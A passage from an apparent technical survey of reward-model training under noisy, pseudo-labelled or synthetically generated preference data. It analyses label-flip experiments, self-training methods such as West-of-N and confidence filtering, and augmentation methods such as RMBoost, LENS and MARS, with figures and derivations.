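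The derivation behind the ceiling can also be checked against Wu's two halving points. If a pair has a fitted margin of m on the original labels, setting the new margin to m/2 gives the flip rate at which it should halve:

$$\varepsilon_{1/2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(1-\tanh^2\frac{m}{4}\right)$$

The result is close to 25% for very small margins, 23.5% for a margin of 1, and 14.9% for a margin of 3. It never exceeds 25%, whatever errors the original labels contain.

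DeBERTa's 16.3% would fit a typical margin of about 2.7, which means that 94% of raters prefer the same response. That is implausibly high for HH-RLHF, where researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. The model was probably overconfident before any labels were flipped, so the flips shrank margins that were already too wide. Gemma's 32.6% lies outside the predicted range. A network that memorises individual labels could keep wide margins despite the flips, but Wu trained for a single pass through the data, which limits memorisation. The derivation correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but not how quickly a particular network's margins will shrink.

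The model can also change which pairs it ranks correctly while its accuracy stays nearly the same. At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unflipped labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may not be due to the flips, because two runs on the same labels would presumably disagree on some pairs too. The disagreement reached 20.4% at a flip rate of 30% and 43.7% at 50%.

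The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose with the noise, from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Wu argues that this reliance on surface features partly explains why flipping labels changes accuracy so little.

Statistical tests can detect damage that does not show up in accuracy. Comparing several training runs revealed the damage even at a 10% flip rate, and a test on single models detected it at rates from 20%. Both methods need either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and a developer who has only doubtful labels may have neither.

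Shen, Sharma and Qin saw similar compression in predicted probabilities. As the flip rate rose, the probability that the preferred response would win moved towards 0.5 for all their models and datasets. It moved fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, a collection of users' votes on chatbot answers. The researchers suspect the HH-RLHF labels were noisier from the start.

Adding noise did improve the models' predicted probabilities. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with synthetic preference labels, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%. If the original model was overconfident, flipping labels would improve its probabilities simply by making them less extreme. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the remaining gap could be in either direction.

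Other noise tests often report only accuracy. *APLOT* (2025), for example, added 20% random noise to a training set of 20,000 pairs and compared reward models by their accuracy on three test sets. This comparison would not detect the kind of compression Wu measured.

### When errors depend on the pair

Aouad and colleagues used noise that falls mostly on pairs of responses with similar scores. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to score 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then paired up the responses and sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry probability, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions.

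They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each model, they used best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses and recorded the largest gain in the big model's score. With noiseless labels, this gain grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Noisy labels produced the same trend but a looser fit, with R² falling from 0.992 to 0.951 for a model with 600 million parameters and from 0.989 to 0.963 for one with 1.7 billion.

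In this study, a third of the labels could be "wrong" without changing the shape of the trend. This is a favourable case because the Bradley-Terry loss already accounts for this kind of randomness. R² measures how well a curve fits, not how high the curve is, so the result does not mean that noisy labels are as useful as noiseless ones. For the smaller model, a plain logarithm fitted the noisy results slightly better, with an R² of 0.954. The study does not compare output ranges, since it rescales each reward model's scores by their own standard deviation.

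*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) argues that noise concentrated on close cases is more realistic than uniform label flips, because annotators disagree most when a choice is ambiguous. Its test applied this noise to labels marking which of two preferences is stronger, not to the preferences themselves.

Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both base models, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. With the close pairs reversed, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

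Reversing the labels on obvious pairs did little damage, which is hard to reconcile with the loss function. The loss gives a wrong label more weight when the model is confident that it is wrong, so reversing obvious pairs should do more harm than reversing close ones. Wu argues that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. That is true of correct labels, because the model soon learns the obvious ones, but it does not explain the result for reversed labels.

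The two studies also differ in how many labels they reversed within the affected group. Wu reversed all of them, while Aouad and colleagues sampled labels so that the better response still wins more often than not, however close the pair. Human errors on close pairs are probably more like those sampled labels, as long as annotators do better than guessing.

Length-dependent errors resemble a real labeller's bias more closely than random flips do. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two on the HH-RLHF data, choosing the length-dependent flips so that the labels came to favour shorter responses. They tested ordinary DPO, a noise-resistant variant called Dr.DPO, and their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop sharply when the model changes slightly. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

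| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of the labels based on length did more damage to ordinary DPO than flipping 40% at random. A method that resists random flips may still not resist biased ones. Dr.DPO handled random flips better than DPO, but it performed worse than DPO once length-based flips reached 20%, and worse than guessing at 40%.

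The earlier derivation explains part of this pattern. Suppose the longer response originally wins half of the pairs and the flips are spread evenly over only those pairs. If 10% of all labels are flipped, 20% of the labels in the affected half are wrong, so most still favour the better response. At 25% overall, half of them are wrong, and beyond that most of them favour the worse response. Dr.DPO roughly fits this, with a modest loss at 10% and a collapse by 20%. Ordinary DPO collapsed earlier than the derivation predicts and then recovered slightly, which may reflect variation between training runs, since the paper reports one value per condition.

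All three methods train a policy directly, so the reward comes from the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses. A separate reward model might react differently to corrupted labels, but it could also learn labeling errors that correlate with response length.

### From injected flips to a teacher's mistakes

When a researcher changes only the labels, any consistent fall in accuracy or margins must come from that change. Testing several flip rates shows how the harm grows as more labels are flipped. These flips add to the errors already in the data. If 10% of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels brings the total to 26%. The original error rate is usually unknown. In a separate part of Wu's study, 50 participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, but some of that disagreement must reflect differences in taste.

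Random flips imitate a teacher's mistakes poorly, because those mistakes tend to recur on similar pairs. Length-dependent flips reproduce that consistency, but they follow one rule chosen in advance, while a teacher may have many unidentified biases. A reward model that tolerates random flips in 30% of its labels could therefore still fail when 30% of its pseudo-labels are wrong.

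## Experiments with self-training on pseudo-labels

In self-training, the wrong labels are a teacher model's mistakes rather than labels that a researcher flipped. When experiments added every pseudo-label to the training data, the results ranged from a slight gain in accuracy to a severe loss, and the quality of the teacher seems to matter most. Adding only the pairs that the teacher ranks most clearly has usually raised accuracy. Few of these experiments measured margins or output range, so they provide much less evidence about range compression.

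### From a single round to a loop

The basic procedure described earlier trains a student once, on the labelled pairs and all the pseudo-labelled ones. Many methods add confidence filtering, which discards pairs if the teacher's probability for the pseudo-label is below a threshold, and then repeat the process. The student becomes the new teacher and labels all the unlabelled pairs again, and a new student trains on those that pass the filter.

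Each round replaces the old pseudo-labels, so the loop can correct an early mistake, but it can also entrench one. For example, if a teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.82, the pair passes a threshold of 0.8, and a student that learns the label may give the same answer a probability of 0.95 in the next round.

### Keeping the best and worst of 64 responses

Pace and colleagues tested a method called West-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps only the best and the worst. Their main experiment used T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and a dataset of 64,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries labelled by humans. They trained the teacher on half of the human labels. For each post in the other half, the policy generated 64 summaries, and the teacher picked the best and worst in a knockout tournament. They then trained the student on equal numbers of human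 and synthetic pairs.

The table compares West-of-N with two simpler ways of choosing the pair. In two-sample self-training, the policy writes two summaries and the teacher labels them, however close they are. The win rate in the last column is how often each reward model's top choice from 64 new summaries beat a single summary from the policy, as judged by a separate model trained on held-out human preferences.

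| Training data | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Accuracy where human raters were confident (%) | Win rate of the best of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Plus two-sample self-training | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Plus best against random | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| Plus best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

Two-sample self-training lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but this could be chance, since Pace and colleagues give one value per method and no spread over training runs. West-of-N scored 2.3 points higher than two-sample self-training, a difference less likely to be chance. They also report that the gain from West-of-N matched or exceeded the gain from adding the other half of the human labels.

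The student's 72.5% accuracy matches the teacher's on this dataset. The teacher had an advantage because it read both summaries together, while the student scored each one alone. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying a more accurate kind of model. Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N helped more with this kind of teacher than with one that scored each summary separately.

They blame wrong pseudo-labels for the poor results of the two simpler methods. A simple calculation supports this for two-sample self-training but not for best against random. Suppose response quality for a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the teacher's score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same variance. The teacher then ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, close to the real teacher's accuracy. If it chooses from 64 responses, its label is correct for about 91% of best-against-random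 pairs and 99.9% of best-against-worst pairs.

Best against random should therefore have far fewer wrong labels than two-sample self-training, yet its student was less accurate on human-labelled pairs. It was better at choosing among the policy's own summaries, with a win rate of 87.0% compared with 85.0% for the two-sample student. The human-labelled pairs contain summaries that the policy was unlikely to write, so a reward model can improve on one kind of text while getting worse on the other. The drop in pairwise accuracy therefore does not prove that the labels were wrong.

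West-of-N's benefit grew with the number of samples, N, up to the maximum of 64. Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, and it agreed with more of the pseudo-labels as N grew. Eventually it agreed with them more often than with human labels that the raters had been confident about.

Filtering the best-and-worst pairs improved results further. Keeping only the pairs with the highest teacher probability improved both accuracy and the quality of the best-of-64 choice. Removing pairs that the policy was unlikely to write improved accuracy less but the best-of-64 choice more. Earlier research on the same summaries had found that filtering human labels by confidence made reward models worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that this happened because filtering shrank the dataset, and that human labels on close pairs are still useful, whereas a teacher's labels on them are much less reliable.

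The West-of-N experiments also repeated the procedure after reinforcement learning, using new responses from the updated policy, with the previous student as teacher. The accuracy gain on human-labelled pairs shrank, but the best-of-64 choices improved significantly. West-of-N helped with all six sets of starting labels, some from humans and some from models, and helped most where the teacher was most accurate.

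### How strong is the West-of-N guarantee?

Pace and colleagues prove a theorem about how often West-of-N labels are correct. Let P* be the true probability that a rater prefers one response to another, and P_θ the teacher's estimate. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any pair. This ε bounds the teacher's error and is not a flip rate. As N grows without limit, the theorem states that

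$$P^*(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

In the proof, the true probability for the chosen pair is at most ε below the teacher's estimate. With unlimited samples, that estimate is at least as high as the teacher's estimate for any other pair, which is in turn at most ε below that other pair's true probability. The true probability for the chosen pair is therefore at most 2ε below that of the most one-sided pair, whose probability the proof takes to be 1.

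This last assumption can fail when raters disagree. If the most one-sided pair that the policy can produce splits raters 90 to 10, the guarantee drops to 0.9 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 70% instead of 80%.

A bigger problem is that the error bound must hold for every possible pair. If raters prefer the better response 75% of the time and the teacher ranks the pair the wrong way round, the teacher's estimate is off by at least 0.25. A single such mistake reduces the guarantee to 50% or less, no better than chance. The teacher on the Reddit summaries disagreed with 27.5% of the held-out labels. Some of those labels may be wrong or reflect divided opinion, but it is unlikely that raters were nearly split on every one of those pairs.

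A low average error does not guarantee a low error on the selected pairs, because choosing the best and worst responses favours pairs on which the teacher is most mistaken. In the calculation with normal errors, the teacher overestimates the quality gap between the best and worst of 64 responses by a factor of two. Almost all the labels are still correct because the true gap is also large.

Rare but severe errors are more dangerous. Suppose 2% of the policy's responses contain a flaw, such as a confident false claim, that makes the teacher score them above all others. With two samples per prompt, about 4% of the pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, and the teacher mislabels them. With 64 samples, about 73% of prompts have at least one flawed response, and the teacher picks it as the best.

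Pace and colleagues recognise this risk and report no sign of it with up to 64 samples. Their results support the method better than the theorem does, but they cover only the teachers and policies tested. A teacher with different systematic errors, or a much larger N, could give different results.

### Repeated rounds with a confidence threshold

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, ran the full loop for three rounds with a threshold of 0.8. For two general-purpose language models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, they combined eight public preference datasets into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. A third model, PairRM, with only 0.4 billion parameters, received no labelled pairs because it was already trained to compare responses. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

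| Model | Labelled pairs | Before self-training (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Trained on all true labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | not tested |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap between training on a few labels and training on all of them for Llama3-8B, and 76% for Gemma-2B. The gains in the third round were small. Each round restarted from the original language model because He and colleagues expected repeated training on the same pairs to cause overfitting.

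The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Llama3-8B reached 83.7% without self-training when it trained on a quarter of the true labels, about 175,000 pairs, so He and colleagues gave it only one sixteenth to leave more room for improvement. In the third round it trained on those 43,750 true labels and about 308,000 pseudo-labels, and reached 84.2%. The pseudo-labels therefore helped about as much as 131,000 more true labels. This is useful if labels are expensive, but it is a smaller benefit than the rise from 68.8% suggests.

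It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the pseudo-labels' content. In Llama3-8B's first round, only about 51,000 pairs, or 8% of the unlabelled data, passed the threshold, yet accuracy rose by 10 points. Adding those pairs more than doubled the length of training. Training a student for equally long on the labelled pairs alone would show how much the extra training contributed, but He and colleagues do not report this comparison.

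Self-training made Gemma-2B more confident, but its accuracy was uneven. Many of its predictions were close to 0.5 at first. After three rounds, it gave the true label a noticeably higher probability on average. Its probabilities also matched actual outcomes better, because it had started out underconfident.

This shift away from 0.5 fits the earlier derivation for a teacher's hard labels. It corrects an underconfident model but would make a well-calibrated one overconfident. All three models compare two responses directly instead of scoring each one, so the experiment can't show whether the range of scores would compress.

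Self-training raised PairRM's accuracy on Safety from 39.8% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on Chat Hard from 53.3% to 43.0%, where it then chose the worse response more often than the better one. He and colleagues attribute this kind of conflict to length. The Chat category tends to reward longer answers and Chat Hard simpler ones, and they suggest that a small model has trouble learning both preferences. Llama3-8B improved on both.

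PairRM was more likely than the other two to reinforce its own preference for length, because it had no true labels to contradict its pseudo-labels. Its average score still rose by 12 points, which hides the drop on Chat Hard.

The rise on Safety is harder to explain. A teacher that is right on only 39.8% of the Safety pairs would mislabel most pairs like them. Either the pairs PairRM was confident about must have been much easier than the benchmark pairs, or training on them must have indirectly changed the model's behaviour on safety questions. He and colleagues suggest that the new data filled a gap in PairRM's original training, but new text without true labels can only help if the teacher labels enough of it correctly.

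### What happens without a filter

He et al. state, citing a textbook, that a student trained on all the pseudo-labels would perform identically to its teacher, but they do not test this. The claim is plausible if the student has the same architecture as its teacher and can reproduce every label. It would then make the same choices on every pair and have the same accuracy, though its margins could still grow.

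Pace and colleagues found slight harm in their two-sample test, but their setup does not meet the conditions for the student to copy the teacher exactly. The student scored each response separately and was trained on human labels as well as pseudo-labels. The teacher compared pairs directly, so it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of individual scores can reproduce.

A strong teacher can make unfiltered pseudo-labels useful. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang et al., 2025) began with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already scored 84.7% on RewardBench. The method alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. The updated policy then answers each prompt again, and the method labels the new answer as better than the old policy's. A filter removes the pairs on which the reward model strongly favours the old answer.

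Shi and colleagues also tried unfiltered self-training, dropping both the automatic label and the filter, so that the reward model labelled whichever answer it scored higher as preferred. This did slightly better on RewardBench than their own method. They attribute the result to the strength of the starting model and warn that a weaker one might do worse. Their own method still produced the better policy.

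The worst outcome came in the robot-control experiments of Liu and colleagues, which also had the weakest starting point. An ensemble of three small networks learned from only 100 labelled pairs, then labelled movements simulated by another learned model. Training on these labels without a filter led to the collapse described earlier. The reward model also kept updating on its own labels while the policy trained, so mistakes could feed back into later rounds.

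The teachers, students and data all differ across these studies, so the results do not contradict one another. They are consistent with the idea that unfiltered self-training roughly preserves the performance of a good teacher and worsens that of a poor one, but none of these studies varied only the teacher's accuracy. Such an experiment would also need to record the margins, because accuracy alone would not reveal overconfidence.

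### What a confidence filter keeps

A confidence filter works because a well-calibrated teacher is wrong less often when its confidence is higher. If the teacher assigns probability p to the chosen response, the label is wrong with probability 1 − p. The table shows the effect of different thresholds for a calibrated teacher whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

| Threshold | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Smallest margin kept |
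|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no filter) | 100% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 5% | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.94 |

Overconfidence in the teacher weakens the filter. If the teacher's margins are twice as large as they should be, a pair that barely passes a threshold of 0.8 has a true probability of 0.67 of being labeled correctly, so its chance of a wrong label is one in three instead of one in five.

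A teacher with compressed margins can instead produce too few pseudo-labels. Random flips at a rate of 20% cap a pair's fitted margin at 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8. A teacher trained on such labels may therefore rank most pairs correctly and still have almost no pairs pass the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but choosing the right value requires some pairs with reliable labels.

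Filtering by teacher confidence also changes which errors the student is trained on. It removes many errors on close pairs, where the teacher's label is little better than a guess, and which would narrow the student's margins. It keeps the confident errors, which are more likely to follow a pattern such as a preference for length and can make the student prefer the wrong response by a wide margin. Filtering should therefore be better at preserving the range of the student's scores than the accuracy of its rankings.

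**Cleaner labels on narrower data.** Liu and colleagues combine two filters. One requires a high average probability across their three reward models, and the other requires the models to agree closely. A stricter filter leaves fewer pairs, and the remaining pairs cover a narrower range of behaviour, which can make the reward model less accurate elsewhere. They derive a bound that shows part of this trade-off:

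$$\mathcal{L} \le \widehat{\mathcal{L}} + \eta\,\Omega + 4\widehat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

Here 𝓛 is the expected loss on new pairs, and the first term on the right is the loss on the training data. η is the share of wrong pseudo-labels, and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. The third term measures how flexible the reward model is. The last term shrinks as N_l and N_u, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled pairs, increase. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

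With a δ of 0.05, increasing the number of pairs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. If 15% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the largest loss is 3, the error term adds 0.45, which more than cancels that gain. Filtering lowers η but leaves fewer pairs, which raises the last term. The bound does not account for narrower coverage, because it assumes that the training pairs represent the pairs on which the model will be used.

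The measured improvement in label accuracy was small. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, accuracy averaged 85.4% with no filter, 86.0% with the confidence filter, 85.1% with the agreement filter and 87.4% with both. The confidence filter alone raised accuracy by 0.6 points, about as much as the spread between runs. The gains stated in the paper's text are larger than those in its table.

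The small change in label accuracy, from 85.4% to 87.4%, is unlikely to explain the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw without the filters. If all the wrong labels were random flips, this change would raise the ceiling on margins only from 1.77 to 1.94. The comparison is indirect because the collapse appeared on two locomotion tasks, while the label accuracies come from the hand tasks. The locomotion labels may have been much worse. If they were not, something besides the overall error rate must have caused the collapse, such as errors concentrated on certain movements or feedback from repeated updates.

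The evidence for a narrow range is also hard to interpret because the plots compare predicted and true rewards after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. If each model's predictions were rescaled by their own minimum and maximum, uniform compression would not show in the plot, and a narrow band would mean that most predictions were close together and a few were far away. The reward model also scores each step of a movement and adds up the scores before comparing two movements. The effect may not have the same size or cause in language models.

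Shi and colleagues filter pairs by difference in score instead of by probability. They remove a pair if the old policy's answer outscores the new one by more than one standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the old policy's answers. If the range of the reward model's scores shrinks uniformly, the threshold shrinks with it, so the same pairs pass. However, they compute the standard deviation across prompts, and each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. Large differences between those constants would raise the threshold and let more wrong labels through.

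The filter keeps pairs on which the reward model's scores slightly contradict the automatic label. Shi and colleagues argue that these pairs contain information the reward model lacks, whereas ordinary self-training can only reinforce its existing preferences. This works only while the policy is still improving. In one run, the reward model scored the new policy's answers higher on 67% of prompts in the second round but only 58% in the fourth, so by its scores about 42% of the unfiltered labels would have been wrong. Shi and colleagues stop the process when the new policy's answers score higher on fewer than 60% of prompts.

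After two rounds, their reward model's RewardBench average rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Almost all of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Chat fell by 1.2 points, Chat Hard rose by the same amount, and Safety did not change.

### Newer rules for choosing labels

The experiments with West-of-N and repeated confidence filtering date from 2024, and their models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Researchers still use the methods as baselines, as MARS does with West-of-N. It is uncertain whether current reward models, which start from a much higher accuracy, would improve as much. He and colleagues' result with a quarter of the labels suggests that they would improve less.

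More recent methods try to make pseudo-labels more reliable by changing how they measure the teacher's confidence. *PerSPL* (2026) trains reward models for individual users and converts scores into preferences with a separate calibration for each user. The calibration uses only labelled examples, so pseudo-labels cannot directly inflate the confidence scores used to select them. The reward model also starts from a new random initialisation in each round, which limits how far mistakes carry over from one round to the next, though they can still return through the pseudo-labels.

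*ConsistRM* (2026) applies self-training to generative reward models and compares each new judgement with the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. If the two conflict, the pair gets a neutral label of 0. This should catch errors that change from round to round, including many that would be effectively random noise for a student model. It would miss errors caused by a bias that persists in every round, such as favouring longer answers.

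*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) instead labels responses one at a time, treating a response as a likely winner if its reward exceeds a threshold and as a likely loser otherwise. This method can use data with only one response per prompt, but it depends on scores being comparable between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure. If the scores for one prompt are all 3 points higher than those for another, a single threshold could label every response to the first prompt a likely winner and every response to the second a likely loser, even when the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly.

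## Experiments with generated and edited responses

In self-training, a teacher model compares two finished responses and labels one as better. Other methods set the label when they generate the responses, for example by asking an LLM to write a worse version of an answer. If the supposedly worse response is not actually worse, the label is wrong, however confident a reward model is about the pair. These methods have raised accuracy in several experiments, but the experiments provide little evidence about range compression. Some of the methods also favour the uncertain pairs that confidence filters discard.

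### Writing a response to fit the label

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) uses the contrasting prompts described earlier. Its labelling errors may not be random, because an LLM trained to be helpful may consistently fail to follow certain kinds of bad instructions.

*RMBoost*, by Shen, Xu and colleagues, is the editing method described earlier, in which the label comes first and an LLM writes the second response to fit it. The paper treats wrong labels as a bias in the training objective, as in the earlier example of a judge that reverses 10% of labels. If a share p of raters would choose a response, a flip rate of ε in effect gives each clean label for that response a weight of

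$$w(p) = 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a flip rate of 10%, the weight is 1.8 if 10% of raters would choose the response, and rises to the 5.8 calculated earlier if only 2% would. The noise therefore inflates the weight of judgements that raters almost never make. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't help, because the bias comes from the objective, not from sampling error.

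Editing reduces this bias only if edits fail less often than a judge makes mistakes. If 2% of edits failed at random, the weight of 5.8 would fall to about 2.

Drawing the label first, and at random, also means that the editor's style alone doesn't predict the label, because the edited response wins half the time. If a developer only asked for worse versions, the original would win every pair, and a reward model could reach a very low loss by recognising the editor's style without learning anything about quality.

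A smaller bias remains if improving an answer is harder than making it worse. For example, if 98% of requests for a worse version succeed but only 80% of requests for a better one do, the labels favour the edited response in half of the pairs, although it is actually better in only 41%. A reward model that recognised the editor's style but could not tell which edits had failed would overrate edited text by about log(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. This could matter if the policy later learned to imitate that style.

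### Changing one quality, or none

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method that divides the attributes of a response into causal ones, which make the response better or worse, and others that only tend to accompany quality. For a medical question, accuracy would be causal and a confident tone would not. Crome edits causal attributes to make labelled pairs, and adds pairs labelled as ties, in which only the other attributes should differ.

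One way to train on a tie is to count it as half a label for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin m is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2 in either direction. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, training on tied pairs that differ only in length would push their margins back towards zero.

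Training on tied pairs can therefore narrow the range of a reward model's scores while improving its accuracy. Part of the original range may have reflected the length or tone of the responses, and losing that part is an improvement.

An edit meant to change accuracy may also change length, which brings back the shortcut that Crome is designed to remove. An edit meant to change only tone may drop a necessary warning, and the tie label then trains the reward model to ignore the loss of quality.

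### Moving points instead of rewriting text

LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?*, makes new pairs by perturbing the embeddings of existing ones. The paper reports that LENS did significantly better than text-based augmentation on standard benchmarks, generated pairs 18 times faster, and used a model 16,000 times smaller.

The reward model in these experiments is a small network that takes an embedding and outputs a score. It trains on real and synthetic pairs together, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the synthetic pairs. *Limited Preference Data?* reports that this arrangement beats full fine-tuning on text-augmented data. That comparison changes both the source of the pairs and the training method, so it does not isolate the value of synthetic embeddings.

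The paper gives a theoretical guarantee that the new pairs approximately preserve the original order. Even so, a perturbation that is harmless when one response is clearly better can mislabel a pair whose responses are close in quality. Suppose the perturbations add a normally distributed error to the true difference in quality between two responses. If the original difference is twice the standard deviation of the error, 2.3% of the new pairs have the wrong order. This rises to 16% when the difference equals one standard deviation and 31% when it is half a standard deviation.

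Any method that copies a label to a modified pair also copies any mistake in that label. If an annotator chose the worse response, every slightly modified version of that pair will probably have the same wrong label.

Ordinary web text can supply training pairs without preference labels. In 2026, training reward models on such pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench v2 by up to 7.7 percentage points on average. The label for each pair must instead come from some property of the text. For example, a document's own continuation could count as better than a passage taken from elsewhere. That label reliably identifies the text that belongs there, but it would be wrong as a preference wherever the original author wrote something false or unhelpful. The gain is evidence that much of what a reward model needs to learn overlaps with what makes text coherent.

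### MARS: more copies of the close pairs

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, spend their augmentation budget mainly on pairs with small margins. Each round has four steps:

1. The current reward model scores both responses in every pair.
2. Each pair receives a share of the paraphrasing budget, which is larger the closer its margin is to zero.
3. A paraphrasing model rewrites the preferred response, the other response, or both. Every version of the preferred response then counts as better than every version of the other.
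4. The reward model trains on the old and new pairs together, and the next round starts from the result.

With Δᵢ for the margin on pair i, the share is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\tau|\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{-\tau|\Delta_j|}}$$

where τ controls how strongly the method favours close pairs. One paraphrase of each response turns one pair into four, and two paraphrases of each turn it into nine. The number of training pairs thus grows faster than the number of paraphrases.

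Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared MARS with training on the original pairs alone, with an equal paraphrasing budget for every pair (uniform augmentation), and with West-of-N. They used 1,000 labelled pairs from each of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and the safety preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base. A small T5 model wrote the paraphrases, with a budget of 2,000 per round.

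The experiments set τ to 0.1, which gives pairs nearly equal shares of the paraphrase budget. For a larger DeBERTa reward model on HH-RLHF, the paper divides 1,000 pairs into five equal groups whose average absolute margins run from 0.10 to 2.74. With those margins, pairs in the group with the smallest margins would receive about 2.2 paraphrases each and those in the group with the largest about 1.7, while an even split would give each pair 2. Rounding to whole paraphrases could widen the gap. Even so, these settings hardly fit the paper's description of confident pairs receiving "little or no augmentation".

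The first round also depends on margins from an off-the-shelf model whose accuracy the paper describes as near chance, so a margin near zero is weak evidence about whether people would find the pair difficult. The method keeps the paraphrases from early rounds, so the better margins from later rounds can change only how the new part of the budget is spent.

MARS targets uncertainty rather than error. Its formula ignores the sign of the margin, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 3 receives as few paraphrases as one it ranks correctly by the same margin. MARS therefore adds little data for some of the model's worst errors. This also gives some protection against bad labels, because the model is sometimes right when it confidently contradicts a label.

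A paraphrase can make a preference label wrong by losing a fact, a qualification or a joke. The experiments removed degenerate and very short paraphrases, but this filter would miss most changes in quality. As with LENS, a small change is most likely to reverse the correct preference in a pair that was already close, and MARS copies those pairs most.

Close pairs also tend to have less reliable labels before any paraphrasing. Suppose half the pairs are close, with a flip rate of 30%, and half are clear, with a flip rate of 5%. The overall flip rate is then 17.5%. If augmentation leaves four versions of each close pair and two of each clear one, the overall rate rises to 21.7%, even if every paraphrase is perfect.

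Paraphrasing a labelled pair adds training examples but no new evidence about which response is better. If five independent raters each make a mistake 30% of the time, their majority label is wrong in 16% of cases. When five paraphrases instead inherit one such rater's label, all five labels are wrong in 30% of cases. When they are wrong, the reward model receives no contradictory labels among the five, so it can learn a large margin in favour of the worse response.

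Copies that all carry the same label can also cause overconfidence when that label is right. When raters disagree about a pair, several copies of a single vote make the preference look certain. Augmenting close pairs this way should therefore widen their margins rather than compress them.

### What the curvature theorem proves

Bhattacharjee and colleagues justify their focus on close pairs with a theorem about curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the model's parameters change. A sharply curved loss pins down the parameters more precisely. For a reward model that is linear in some features of the text, the curvature from one pair is

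$$c(\Delta)\,\psi\psi^{\top},\qquad c(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

where ψ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The factor c is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Other things being equal, a close pair contributes about five times as much curvature as a clear one.

The theorem compares the original data with a mixture in which a share α is original and the rest is augmented. It assumes that margins are at least γ_org on the original pairs and at most γ_aug on the augmented ones, with γ_aug smaller. It also assumes that the augmented pairs vary in every direction at least β times as much as the originals. The curvature of the mixture is then at least

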